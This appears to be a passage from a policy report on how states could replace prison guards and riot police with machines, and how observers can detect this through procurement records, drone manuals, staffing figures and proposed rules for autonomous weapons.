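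Hill (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the state fired more than 2,000 strikers. Nieberg (2026), in *New York Guardsmen worked almost a million hours as prison guards*, put the number at 3,000. Replacing them has been slow and expensive. Nearly 2,600 Guard members were still working in the prisons in August 2026, at a cost of about $50 million a month. Russell (2026), in *NY's prison system is in crisis*, found that the state sent more than 660 new officers to prisons in 2025 and that over 250 of them had resigned by the end of the year. In August 2025, the state was still locking some people in for more than 21 hours a day, according to the news site New York Focus.

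Hochul could break the strike because she had thousands of soldiers who had no quarrel with her. A ruler facing an uprising may not have such soldiers, and any he sends to prisons are unavailable to control the streets. The strike also spread to nearly every prison within five days, and picket lines at prison gates make the evening news. Both are reasons to rate prison staff as a somewhat stronger check on a ruler than their isolation suggests.

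### Counting, watching, moving and feeding

Hong Kong announced its smart prison program in February 2019, four months before the mass protests that later sent many people to its prisons. The commissioner cited riots and escapes abroad, although Hong Kong had not had a successful escape in 11 years, according to *CSD to develop smart prison system* (2019). After more than 40 trials, the Correctional Services Department turned Tai Tam Gap into the city's first smart prison in 2021. The Standard's *First smart prison at Tai tam* describes a computer platform there that shows the number of prisoners in real time, so officers no longer have to rely on counting them on foot. Wristbands can report each prisoner's location and heart rate.

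The department ran a trial at another Hong Kong prison, Pik Uk, with 12 cameras in a dormitory, including two in the toilet. OpenGov Asia reports that an alarm sounds when the software detects a fight, a collapse or self-harm, but officers still have to respond in person. Hong Kong also still employs roughly 7,000 prison staff for about 10,000 prisoners, a far higher ratio of staff to prisoners than New York's.

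In mainland China, Yancheng prison near Beijing, whose inmates include disgraced officials, was putting cameras and sensors in every cell in 2019, with software to write a daily report on each prisoner. A leaked official manual for the camps in Xinjiang, where China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017, required cameras to cover the dormitories without blind spots. But the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold also counted more than 90,000 police and other security jobs advertised in the region in about a year. The largest recent program of mass detention therefore came with a surge in hiring, though better software might reduce the number of people a state would need for such a program today.

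South Korea tried robots much earlier. In 2012 its justice ministry tested wheeled robots with three-dimensional cameras in a prison in Pohang. They patrolled the corridors at night and alerted human guards to any trouble, according to *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* (Yirka, 2012). *South Korean robot prison guards* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) gives the budget for a one-month trial as $864,000. No Korean prison is publicly known to have put the robots into regular service afterwards. A fixed camera can monitor a corridor for less money, and neither machine can physically intervene.

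Singapore is the most explicit about wanting fewer guards. Its prison service launched a strategy called "Prisons Without Guards" in 2017. In GovInsider's *Singapore wants a prison without guards*, Soh Wai Wah, then the commissioner, says his vision is deliberately provocative and that he doesn't plan to cut staff. Officers would spend their time on rehabilitation instead of patrols. Singapore has a shrinking workforce and few officers for each prisoner, so it has good reasons for the strategy unrelated to making a ruler safer.

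Much of the strategy concerns routine work. Prisoners order food at kiosks with a wrist tag, so officers don't have to write the orders down, according to Mothership's *Changi Prison has new tech able to detect fights in cells* (2018). Video appointments with doctors save escorted trips to the hospital. According to Justice Trends' *Technology Implementation Case*, the service has also been exploring software that detects falls and fights in passageways, which could let prisoners walk around inside without an escort. Cameras already cover all the areas prisoners use, and two prisons have tested software meant to detect aggressive behavior. The service plans to extend this software to every prison from 2028.

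### A robot with pepper spray

Singapore's prison service planned to start a three-month trial of its newest machine, a robot called PROTECT, in three prisons in October 2026. The robot weighs 510 kilograms, is about as tall as a short adult, and can patrol a set route by itself. If prisoners fight and ignore a warning, it can spray them with an irritant from up to five meters away for about 20 seconds, until officers arrive (Mujibah, 2026, *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*).

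PROTECT patrols autonomously, but Singapore Prison Service (2026) states that an officer in a control center decides whether to use its spray and triggers it remotely. The officer can refuse to spray, but she no longer has to enter the yard, where a prisoner could explain himself to her or another officer could pull her back.

The trial probably won't show whether the robot makes prisons safer. Singapore Prison Service's *SPS and YRSG Annual Statistics Release for 2025* gives a rate of 76.7 assaults per 10,000 prisoners, up from 54.4 a year earlier. With about 8,900 prisoners, that is about 68 assaults a year, or 17 every three months, nationwide. The rate counts only assaults that led to aggravated charges, so the robots may encounter more scuffles than that, but three robots can hardly change the national rate noticeably.

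Searching and restraining remain the hardest prison jobs to automate. Hong Kong has tested a robotic arm that searches prisoners' feces for drugs. Singapore wants humanoid robots to search cells, and plans to have the first humanoids working alongside its police, prison and rescue officers by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). The agency developing them still has to improve their hands and sense of touch. A robot that can feel for a blade inside a mattress might still be unable to restrain a prisoner, which is as hard as arresting someone in a crowd.

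Immigration detention in the United States still relies on human guards. Congress provided $45 billion for it in July 2025, largely to expand capacity. The government has automated much more of its monitoring of migrants outside detention.

### Electronic tags

An electronic tag, usually locked around the ankle, reports its wearer's location and alerts a monitoring center if the wearer leaves home at the wrong time or cuts the strap. One operator can watch many wearers, and the state doesn't have to feed or house them.

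In mid-2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, was monitoring about 183,000 people outside detention. Most checked in through a phone app that compares a selfie with a stored photograph, and about 24,000 wore ankle monitors. In June 2025 ICE told its staff to fit the monitors whenever possible. In Singapore, 2,541 of the 11,427 people under the prison service's control at the end of 2025 were living outside prison, some of them in home detention with a tag. The service has begun testing unstaffed cubicles where people on drug supervision give urine samples at any hour.

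But an electronic tag can't physically hold anyone. In December 2014 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny left house arrest to join a protest in Moscow, and police had to take him home. A few days later he cut off his tag and announced it online. Tags therefore move part of the power to refuse from jailers to the officers who respond to alerts.

Tagging opponents still requires the cooperation of far fewer officers than imprisoning them. In 2025, 96.3 percent of Singapore's ordinary prisoners on community programs completed them, but only 64.5 percent of those from its drug rehabilitation centers did. If 10,000 tagged opponents broke their conditions as often as these two groups failed to complete their programs, police would have about 370 to 3,550 cases to handle over the length of a program. Holding the same 10,000 people in prison would take about 4,000 officers at New York's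 normal staffing.

For a ruler, a tagged opponent is worse than an imprisoned one, because she can talk to her family and neighbors and perhaps organize from home. The tag also works only while she believes she will be jailed for removing it. Tags could let a state reserve its cells and guards for people who disobey, but they can't replace prisons altogether. In a democracy, tags often keep people out of prison and let them keep their jobs, so a growing tagging program is weak evidence of entrenchment unless political opponents are wearing the tags.

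### Witnesses, and people with keys

Supporters of prison machines point out that guards can be cruel and corrupt. The Los Angeles Times noted about the Korean trial that a robot won't take a bribe or attack someone without provocation. There is strong evidence for this side from New York, where body cameras recorded officers beating Robert Brooks. The officers had not activated the cameras, which kept recording video in standby mode.

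Human witnesses can cover up abuse, as officers allegedly did after the death of Messiah Nantwi, a 22-year-old prisoner, on 1 March 2025. Newsday reports that an emergency team of regular officers had come to his housing unit to help National Guard members. Officers struck him dozens of times with fists, boots and batons. According to the indictment described by Prison Legal News, officers then met at a diner to invent a cover story. Lawyers for New York's prisoners have asked for more cameras.

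Cameras protect prisoners only if someone outside the prison can get the recordings. New York's attorney general published the Brooks footage, and prosecutors used it. In a dictatorship, the people who order a beating may also control the recording, in which case a witness has to smuggle evidence out. A Syrian military photographer known as Caesar did this in 2013, when he fled with some 53,000 pictures, about half of which showed people who had died in government custody. His job was to photograph the bodies. If a fixed camera had taken the pictures and software had filed them, he would not have been there to copy them.

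An administrator would still have run the database and might have leaked even more than Caesar did, but a ruler could vet one person closely.

Guards can also release prisoners or abandon their posts. On 8 December 2024, as Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria, guards abandoned the notorious Saydnaya prison and rebels broke open the cells. Rumors spread that more people were trapped underground behind electronic doors, and officials appealed to former staff for the codes. Rescue workers searched and found no hidden cells, but in a more automated prison, people could be trapped this way. An observer should therefore find out what the doors do when power or communications fail, and whether anyone on site has a key that works without the computer.

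### What a prison without guards would need

For prisons, replacement means that a state can detain enough people to break an uprising, and hold them for several weeks, without needing anyone who could refuse to admit prisoners, let them out or walk off the job. None of the prisons described here comes close to this. They use machines to count and watch prisoners, but they still have staff.

A cruel government could reach the threshold with less technology than a decent one, because it could drop most of what a prison is supposed to do. If prisoners never leave their cells, nobody has to escort them, and a machine can push food through a hatch. The government would still need people to put new prisoners in cells, search them, treat the sick, repair broken plumbing and locks, subdue anyone who resists and remove the dead.

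Suppose a ruler holds 10,000 people this way, and one cell must be opened each day for every 200 prisoners. If each of those 50 openings takes three staff an hour, about 26 people working 40-hour weeks can handle them. If police also bring in 1,000 new prisoners a week, and each takes two officers an hour to search and lock up, another 50 people are needed. Fewer than a hundred trusted people could then do what took about 2,000 at the emergency staffing level in New York. These workloads are invented, and a riot or an epidemic would raise them sharply, but they suggest that a state could remove most guards' power to refuse long before it had a robot that could restrain a prisoner.

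Most of the remaining work in this example is at the gate, so an observer should look at who receives new prisoners before looking at the cameras and patrol robots. A shrinking staff is not enough evidence that machines have replaced people. In November 2026 New York's prison vacancies fell partly because the state had eliminated budgeted jobs while the number of prisoners rose, according to *Cayuga prison leads New York in security and support staff vacancies* (2026), and no machine had taken over those jobs.

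## Finding replacement in procurement records

A state that replaces guards with machines has to acquire the machines, and many governments publish what they buy. Procurement notices often appear months before the machines do, and may name the unit that wants them, the number ordered and the supplier. But a contract doesn't prove that machines have replaced anyone, because a drone may sit in a warehouse while officers do the work as before.

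### Searching and coding the records

An observer first has to decide which records to use. These four differ a lot in what they contain.

| Records | What an observer can find there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| USAspending, the US Treasury's spending database | Federal contracts and grants, including grants that pay for local police equipment | Classified contracts, and purchases that cities make with their own money |
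| Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's tenders database | Calls for bids and awards from public bodies across the EU | Secret purchases and most small ones (the threshold for central government supplies is about €140,000) |
| Chinese Government Procurement Network | Notices from central and local offices since 2001, some with long technical attachments | Secret purchases, and notices that officials never posted or later took down |
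| California's yearly reports on police "military equipment" | The drones, robots, tear gas and similar equipment each force owns, how it used them and what they cost | Equipment outside the legal definition |

The Californian reports are the most useful of these because police must list what they own and how they used it, as well as what they bought. The yearly cost they report includes staff, and the law also covers borrowed equipment.

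The next step is to choose search terms. For *State of Surveillance*, its 2020 study of Chinese surveillance purchases, the online magazine ChinaFile counted a notice only if it contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and listed a relevant office as the purchaser. Some irrelevant notices still got through. For example, the word *ping'an* is part of the name of a surveillance program called Safe Cities, but it also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names.

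An observer could search for replacement by combining terms for a machine (drone, robot, unmanned vehicle), a means of force (tear gas, stun grenade, remote weapon station) and a buyer (riot police, border guard, prison service). Separate searches for parts and supplies could also help, since a ministry can buy an ordinary drone in one contract and the mechanism that drops the gas in another. Repeat orders can indicate use, since a police force that orders gas cartridges for its drones every spring is probably using them.

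Then the observer has to remove duplicates, because one purchase can produce an announcement, a correction and an award notice. ChinaFile's search returned 76,375 notices, but only 22,061 of them named a winning bidder, so counting every notice as a purchase could overstate the total more than threefold. Counting only the notices that name a winner would probably understate it, because officials don't always post the result. The safest approach is to link all the notices for one purchase, taking its purpose from the first and its price from the last.

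Each purchase then needs three codes: the enforcement role it serves, the machine's grade, and whether it watches people or applies force to them.

| Purchase | Role | Grade | Watches or applies force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-dropping drones like those in Tirana | Riot control | Remote-controlled | Applies force |
| Singapore's PROTECT robot | Prisons | Remote-controlled, because an officer triggers the spray | Both |
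| Surveillance towers on the US border | Border control | Autonomous | Watches |
| Police facial recognition software | Several | Depends on who acts on a match | Watches |

The grade should describe the act of force and not the patrol, or PROTECT would count as autonomous.

Many purchases will be impossible to code fully. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. It does not count them by technique or task, because some requests gave too little detail and others combined several tasks. An observer should include an "unclear" code and report how often they used it.

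AI can do the first round of coding, as it did in that study, but someone should read every contract it codes as armed. Suppose 10 contracts in 1,000 are for armed machines. A program that finds nine of them and wrongly flags just 2 percent of the other 990 will code about 29 contracts as armed. Only nine of those will be correct, but a person can read all 29 in an afternoon.

The last step is to compare the machines a unit buys with that unit's headcount over the year or two after the purchase. Headcount is a better measure than pay, which rises with inflation.

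### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious use of such records so far. It matched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts in which one of these companies sold to a public security buyer. These buyers included police, border control and national security units, but also "smart city" offices, so some of the purchases may have had little to do with political control. The method also infers what was bought mainly from who sold it, and some of these companies sell ordinary cameras too.

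They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats that a global news database recorded in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's summary figures, roughly 18 more incidents led to 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter.

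Police might have bought the software anyway in places where unrest was growing. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather as an instrumental variable, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people turn out on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Weather can also affect local incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for both made little difference.

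It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. The economists instead measured how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in each place. Where police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller, though the standard errors imply a range from almost no reduction to about a half. Facial recognition in hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than a local taste for technology.

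The quarter is not settled, however, because nobody assigned the software at random. A prefecture that buys a lot of it may also pay more informers.

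## Finding replacement in rules, staffing and unit structure

A purchase record can show that a police force owns twenty drones that drop tear gas, but not whether anyone may use them, who has to approve a flight, or whether the officers who used to throw gas grenades by hand are leaving. An observer has to look for that in documents on the force's rules, staffing and unit structure.

Operating manuals and use-of-force rules set out what a machine may do and on whose orders. Training syllabuses show what officers still practice. If a riot course cuts shield drill from 60 hours to 10 and adds a drone module, a few years later the force may be unable to field a line of officers with shields. Staffing tables list the posts that exist, recruitment targets show how many people the force still plans to hire, and unit charts show who commands the machines. Many democratic police forces publish most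 of this. In closed countries an observer may have only leaked manuals and job advertisements of the kind researchers counted in Xinjiang.

### Which clauses matter

In a drone manual, which is mostly about airspace, training and paperwork, the first clause to look for is the one on weapons. It may ban them outright, or ban them unless a named official agrees, in which case that official can arm the drones without anyone else's approval. The approval clause should give the rank of whoever authorizes each use and specify whether they must do so beforehand.

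An observer should then check whether the operator may decline. Some manuals let the pilot decide whether to fly, while others might require a launch within a set number of seconds of a call. The manual should also have a clause on what the machine does if its radio link fails.

Two other clauses are easy to overlook. One lets officers deviate from the manual in an emergency, which may undo every ban in it. The other sets out who can amend the manual. A ban that a police chief can delete alone at any time is much weaker than one whose removal requires a vote or a judge's approval.

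### The New Orleans drone manual

The New Orleans Police Department has published several versions of its drone manual, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)*. The table compares the 2024 version with the one dated 21 June 2026 and shows how much can change in a few lines.

| Clause | February 2024 | 21 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on drones | Banned | Allowed with the superintendent's prior written approval |
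| "Specialized weapons" against people at protests and special events | Banned | Banned |
| Who approves a flight | A captain or someone more senior | Any supervisor, for flights other than first-responder calls |
| Uses not listed in the manual | Only with the superintendent's written approval beforehand | With the superintendent's written approval |
| Whether the pilot may decline | The pilot makes the final decision to fly | The same |
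| Loss of the radio link | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Reporting | Quarterly review and a yearly public report | Flight reports on a public dashboard, with exceptions for security and privacy |

The manual gives the pilot the final decision in a clause about unsafe conditions, so that clause doesn't create a right to refuse on grounds of conscience. But a pilot who didn't want to fly could quietly shirk by calling the wind too strong, since the manual requires a report only after a flight.

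When the first version of the New Orleans police drone manual took effect on 7 February 2024, an observer could infer that the department had publicly ruled out armed drones and that outsiders had checked the text. The police were then under a consent decree, a court-supervised reform agreement. According to the department's *NOPD Receives Approval on Done Operation Policy*, the Justice Department and the decree's monitor approved the manual after nearly a year of work that included a public hearing. The observer could not infer that the ban would hold in an emergency, because both versions let officers depart from the procedures if an emergency makes it necessary or if a captain overseeing the operation agrees. Court supervision ended in November 2025, so the department no longer needed those two approvals to revise the text.

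**21 June 2026.** The new text had a revision date and wasn't marked as a draft, so anyone who found it on the department's website could reasonably conclude that it was in force. It showed that somebody had written a procedure for arming drones, but not that the department owned a weapon to mount or that the superintendent had approved one. The text did not allow the use of armed drones against protesters. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* points out that federal aviation rules also prohibit flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon."

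On 24 June, the city council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on a docking station and a first-responder drone program in the French Quarter. The supplier was Skydio, whose chief executive had backed away from its no-weapons promise nine days earlier. An observer could infer that more drones would soon be sent to emergency calls. A city would buy the same docking station for unarmed drones, so the vote did not show a plan to arm them, even when read alongside the new arming clause. The police had told the council that these drones would not carry weapons, and a captain had said in April that none of the current ones did.

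By 1 July, a local group, Eye on Surveillance, had noticed the clause and started calling council members. The June text disappeared from the website on 30 June. A version dated the next day banned "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind," which is broader than the 2024 ban and would probably cover tear gas. The department told 404 Media that earlier versions were drafts for review before it adopted the current policy, and that it would not arm its drones. It did not answer questions about how or why the draft had been published.

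The department's explanation is plausible. The clause was gone within ten days, it contradicted what officers had told the council, and no one has reported a purchase of weapons for the drones. But an unlabeled draft with a revision date is a strange thing to publish on a public website by accident. The sequence also fits a department that changed its mind once activists noticed, and the public record doesn't show which happened. An observer can conclude little more than that someone thought arming the drones was worth providing for.

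The episode is weak evidence about entrenchment, because a city police chief who can arm a drone is very different from a ruler nobody can remove. It is mostly useful for showing how often to check the rules. An observer who downloaded the manual once a year would have seen a ban in both 2025 and July 2026 and missed the text in between. Saving a dated copy every week and comparing it with the last one takes a few minutes.

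### Rules that nobody follows

A manual shows what officers are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage* (Romero and Whittington, 2026) examined about 1,000 New Orleans police drone flight records from January 2025 to January 2026. The 2024 manual, which applied at the time, required a captain's approval for every flight, but the supervisor's approval was missing from 94.1 percent of the records. The records for a later batch of 187 flights no longer had a column for the supervisor.

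Romero and Whittington work for Eye on Surveillance and the ACLU of Louisiana, which want the program suspended. A missing entry also doesn't prove that nobody approved the flight, because a captain may have agreed over the radio. But without an entry, nobody can check, so the captain's power to refuse may have existed only in the written rules.

The council voted in August to require regular public reports, before Romero and Whittington presented these findings. Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026) reports that the department released a map of its flights at the end of that month. Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick called the program's opponents "a minority voice" and cited a survey showing majority support for the police's use of new technology. Romero and Whittington were still objecting at the time to the looser 2026 clauses on reporting and unlisted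 uses. Those clauses affect every flight, though the fight over weapons had drawn most of the attention.

### The US military's rules on autonomous weapons

The most important American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and last known to have been revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it doesn't require a "human in the loop" either, although people often assume it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

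"Appropriate" could mean that a person decides on every shot, or only on where to send the machine that morning. The directive therefore relies heavily on procedure. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless the weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

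Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole and cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. According to Breaking Defense, either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to trigger the review, or any that was had received a waiver. The spokesperson's statement fits both explanations, so an observer could not tell from it whether any weapon had received a waiver.

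The directive does contain a good model for a link-failure clause. In the 2012 version, if a weapon on an unmanned vehicle normally attacks only targets that a person has selected, it must not start selecting new ones when it loses communications. Jamming the radio therefore doesn't remove the need for an operator.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should also count the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them as an autonomous weapon, because people still tend to apply the definition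 only to the drone itself. That would also help observers, because a rule about drones alone would miss a system in which each drone has a human pilot who only confirms targets that a program has already chosen.

Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling models that the military has deployed. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means of doing this, but the rule also covers companies that might have built one.

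The directive applies to the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover city police, prison staff or border agents. Even a military unit could fly a remote-controlled gas drone over a crowd without triggering the senior review, because the drone doesn't select its own targets. The Posse Comitatus Act usually keeps federal troops out of law enforcement, but a president can set it aside by invoking the Insurrection Act. The directive would still apply to soldiers deployed that way, but it contains no special rule about using autonomous weapons on Americans.

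### Rules that would keep a check in place

Forethought proposes rules for military AI that would fill such gaps. Besides the ban on firing at citizens and the duty to refuse unlawful orders, it wants to prevent any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Low-ranking officers could each command a small group of machines, so a general could reach a large number of them only through human subordinates. Or the machines could operate as one large force whose orders need approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders.

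These two designs protect against different things. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed robots, commanded by 100 lieutenants with ten robots each. A ruler who needs 300 robots to seize the capital only has to find 30 obedient lieutenants. If half of the 100 refuse, he still has 500 robots. If instead five people must all approve the operation, and each independently has an even chance of refusing, the operation goes ahead only about 3 percent of the time.

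But a ruler can vet five people much more easily than a hundred. The lieutenants who refuse also keep control of their robots, and facing 500 robots could deter him. A country could reasonably adopt both designs, requiring several people to approve any large operation and putting small groups of robots under separate officers in case the approvers are loyal to the ruler.

Forethought also wants a human-controlled remote off-switch that runs on simple, fixed code, so it doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. An observer should find out who holds the switch. A court or legislature that held it would have an independent power to stop the machines, but if only the president had it, he could use it to disable any unit that turned against him. Armies also have a legitimate worry about off-switches, because an enemy who managed to trigger one could disable their robots mid-battle.

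Forethought also proposes applying such rules according to what machines can do, rather than their intended use. It would put similar safeguards on a fleet of general-purpose robots if a government could quickly turn the fleet into an armed force. An observer should therefore check manuals for general-purpose robots as well as those for weapons.

Few governments have adopted anything like these rules, so their absence in a particular country is weak evidence of replacement. A government removing an existing rule is stronger evidence, particularly if the rule required a second person's approval.

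### What a unit chart can show

A unit chart shows how many people an order passes through before it reaches the machine. If a drone squad belongs to the riot police, its orders probably come through the riot commander, who can refuse to pass them on. If it reports directly to the president's office, its orders bypass the commander, even though he keeps his job and all his officers. A new unit with its own recruitment and barracks and a commander from the ruler's family would be even more worrying.

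The United States is planning a large reorganization of this kind. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. By the end of September the plan had grown into a full combatant command, the military's twelfth (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). In early December the command was still a proposal, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes new internal deadlines for settling its details.

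The plan shows that the Pentagon expects autonomous systems to be important enough for a four-star headquarters, but not that they will replace soldiers or that anyone intends to use them at home. Combatant commands exist mainly to fight foreign enemies, and the United States, facing China and Russia, has obvious reasons to want one for drones. When the details appear, an observer should check whether the command has any domestic mission and how many officers an order passes through between the secretary and the machines. The service components could add people who can refuse an order, or they could just train crews and hand them over to the command.

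### A staffing test

A force that buys machines and then shrinks may have replaced people with them, or it may have bought them because nobody would take the job. An analyst can tell which by finding out who or what now does the work of the missing staff.

Two hypothetical cities each had 1,000 riot officers three years ago and have 700 today. Both still cover the same districts and as many protests as before. If an officer works 1,600 hours a year, each city has lost 480,000 hours of work a year. All the figures in the table are invented.

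| Evidence | City with a shortage | City with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted posts, formerly 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Vacancies | 300 | 0 |
| Recruitment target for next year | 250 | 30 |
| Extra overtime (hours a year) | 280,000 | 14,000 |
| Work by officers borrowed from elsewhere (hours a year) | 130,000 | 6,000 |
| Work no longer done, such as routine patrols (hours a year) | 50,000 | 10,000 |
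| Hours still unexplained | 20,000 | 450,000 |
| Officers facing a crowd of 20,000, formerly 400 | 380 | 150 |

In the first city, tired and borrowed officers are covering almost all the work of the missing staff. Each officer works about 400 extra hours a year, or roughly one more shift a week. The city is still trying to hire, and the crowd still faces nearly as many officers who could refuse orders.

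In the second city, overtime, borrowing and dropped work explain only 30,000 of the 480,000 hours. Machines might be doing the work of up to about 280 officers in the remaining 450,000 hours, though better shift planning or less paperwork could also have saved some of that time. The observer should compare the unexplained hours with flight logs, maintenance records and orders for gas cartridges. A fall in posts alone does not show replacement, since New York cut prison jobs without machines taking them over.

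The last row matters most for the power to refuse. The second city used to send 400 officers to a large protest and now sends 150, with drones dropping gas in front of them, so it has replaced part of the police line. If the machines had only taken over patrols and camera-watching, the city could have lost 300 officers and still sent 400 to the protest. That would have been a big change in policing, but in riot control the machines would only have been assisting officers.

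The officers may also have moved to another force. A government can transfer 300 people from the city police to a new national force, which would look like replacement in the city's figures and expansion in the national force's. It helps to add up the headcount of every force that polices protests, and to find out whether the officers who left were the ones most willing to refuse.

Forces will often start using drones to cover a staff shortage and only later use them to replace officers. The Lens' *NOPD floats 'Drone as First Responder' model, raising privacy concerns* reports that Kirkpatrick suggested sending drones to districts where officers were stretched too thin, an ordinary reason to want them. But after five years of filling gaps with drones, a city may delete the vacant posts to save money. The best time to check is when applicants come back, for instance in a recession. A force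 that had bought drones only because it couldn't hire would start filling its vacancies again. If it turns qualified people away and keeps the drones, it isn't going to replace the officers who left with people, whatever its reason for first buying drones.

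## Armed police robots in democracies and the problem of false alarms

American police have used, bought or proposed armed robots on and off for ten years, usually for use against a lone gunman. This can look like a state replacing its enforcers, so an observer who treats every such proposal as a sign of entrenchment will raise many false alarms.

How well a sign works depends on its sensitivity, the share of cases with entrenchment in which it is present, and its specificity, the share of cases without entrenchment in which it is absent. Suppose, using invented counts, that 10 of 200 countries have a ruler who is entrenching himself by replacing his enforcers, and that the sign an observer looks for is police buying or proposing an armed robot.

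| | Entrenchment (10 countries) | No entrenchment (190 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Police buy or propose an armed robot | 8 | 57 |
| They don't | 2 | 133 |

The sensitivity is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and the specificity is 133 out of 190, or 70 percent. That sounds fairly good, but the observer would raise 65 alarms and only eight would be right. Most countries in the example have no entrenchment, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real cases to find. The sign still carries some information, because it appears in 80 percent of the entrenchment cases and 30 percent of the others. (The ratio of those two percentages is called a likelihood ratio.)

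A stricter sign would reduce false alarms. Suppose the observer counts only countries where police have armed machines for use on crowds and have also cut the officers who used to face those crowds. If that is true of five of the ten entrenchment cases and four of the other 190 countries, five of the nine alarms are correct, but the observer now misses half of the real cases.

The number of police agencies in a country also affects how often one of them proposes an armed robot. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. If each had a one in a thousand chance of proposing an armed robot in a given year, about 18 would do so, and a year with no proposals would almost never happen. A country with one national police force and the same odds would see a proposal about once in a thousand years. A police force's proposal for armed robots is therefore almost no evidence about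 the United States as a whole, but could be substantial evidence about a country with a single force.

### Dallas and New York

On 7 July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and wounded nine other people. After hours of failed negotiations, police attached a pound of the explosive C4 to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot close to him by remote control and detonated the explosive, killing him. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, describes this as the first deliberate killing by an armed police robot in the United States. The police chief, David Brown, said any other option would have put his officers in grave danger.

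According to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022), the killing started an argument about the ethics of using robots this way and what it might lead to. A grand jury declined to charge the officers. Brown retired within months of the attack.

Everyone who prepared, drove or detonated the robot knew what they were doing and could have refused. Without it, officers would have had to rush the gunman or wait him out. The robot kept them out of his line of fire but did not replace any of them, so it was assistance.

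New York's police leased an unarmed Spot robot dog in 2020 to look inside dangerous places before officers went in, and videos of it in the city's streets and public housing caused an outcry. In March 2021 two city council members, Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson, introduced a bill to stop the police from using armed robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended the bill as a model for other cities. It did not pass, but the police ended the lease in April 2021. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2022) points out that the trial never involved any discussion of weapons, and that Spot's maker forbids customers to arm it.

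Two years later, in April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced that the police would bring back the robot dog. They would buy two, again unarmed, for about $750,000. Adams abandoned his campaign for a second term in 2025 and left office at the end of that year.

### Axon's drones and San Francisco's robots

In June 2022 Axon, which makes Taser shock weapons, announced plans for small drones that could fire a Taser at a school shooter. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's outside ethics board had already voted against even a limited police trial of such drones. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project, according to Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing* (2022).

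WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) reports that an Axon executive again discussed Taser drones that year as a future possibility.

San Francisco's dispute began after a California transparency law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use, so the city's police had to write down what their robots were for. On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let them use robots carrying explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative remained. Only a few senior officers could approve such a use. Civil liberties groups campaigned against the policy, which EFF called "a spectacularly dangerous idea".

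A week later the board reversed itself and banned the city's police from using robots for deadly force. The Robot Report describes the new vote as unanimous and the ban as temporary. In June 2026 EFF still cited San Francisco as the first city to adopt such a ban, though it considered the ban too narrow.

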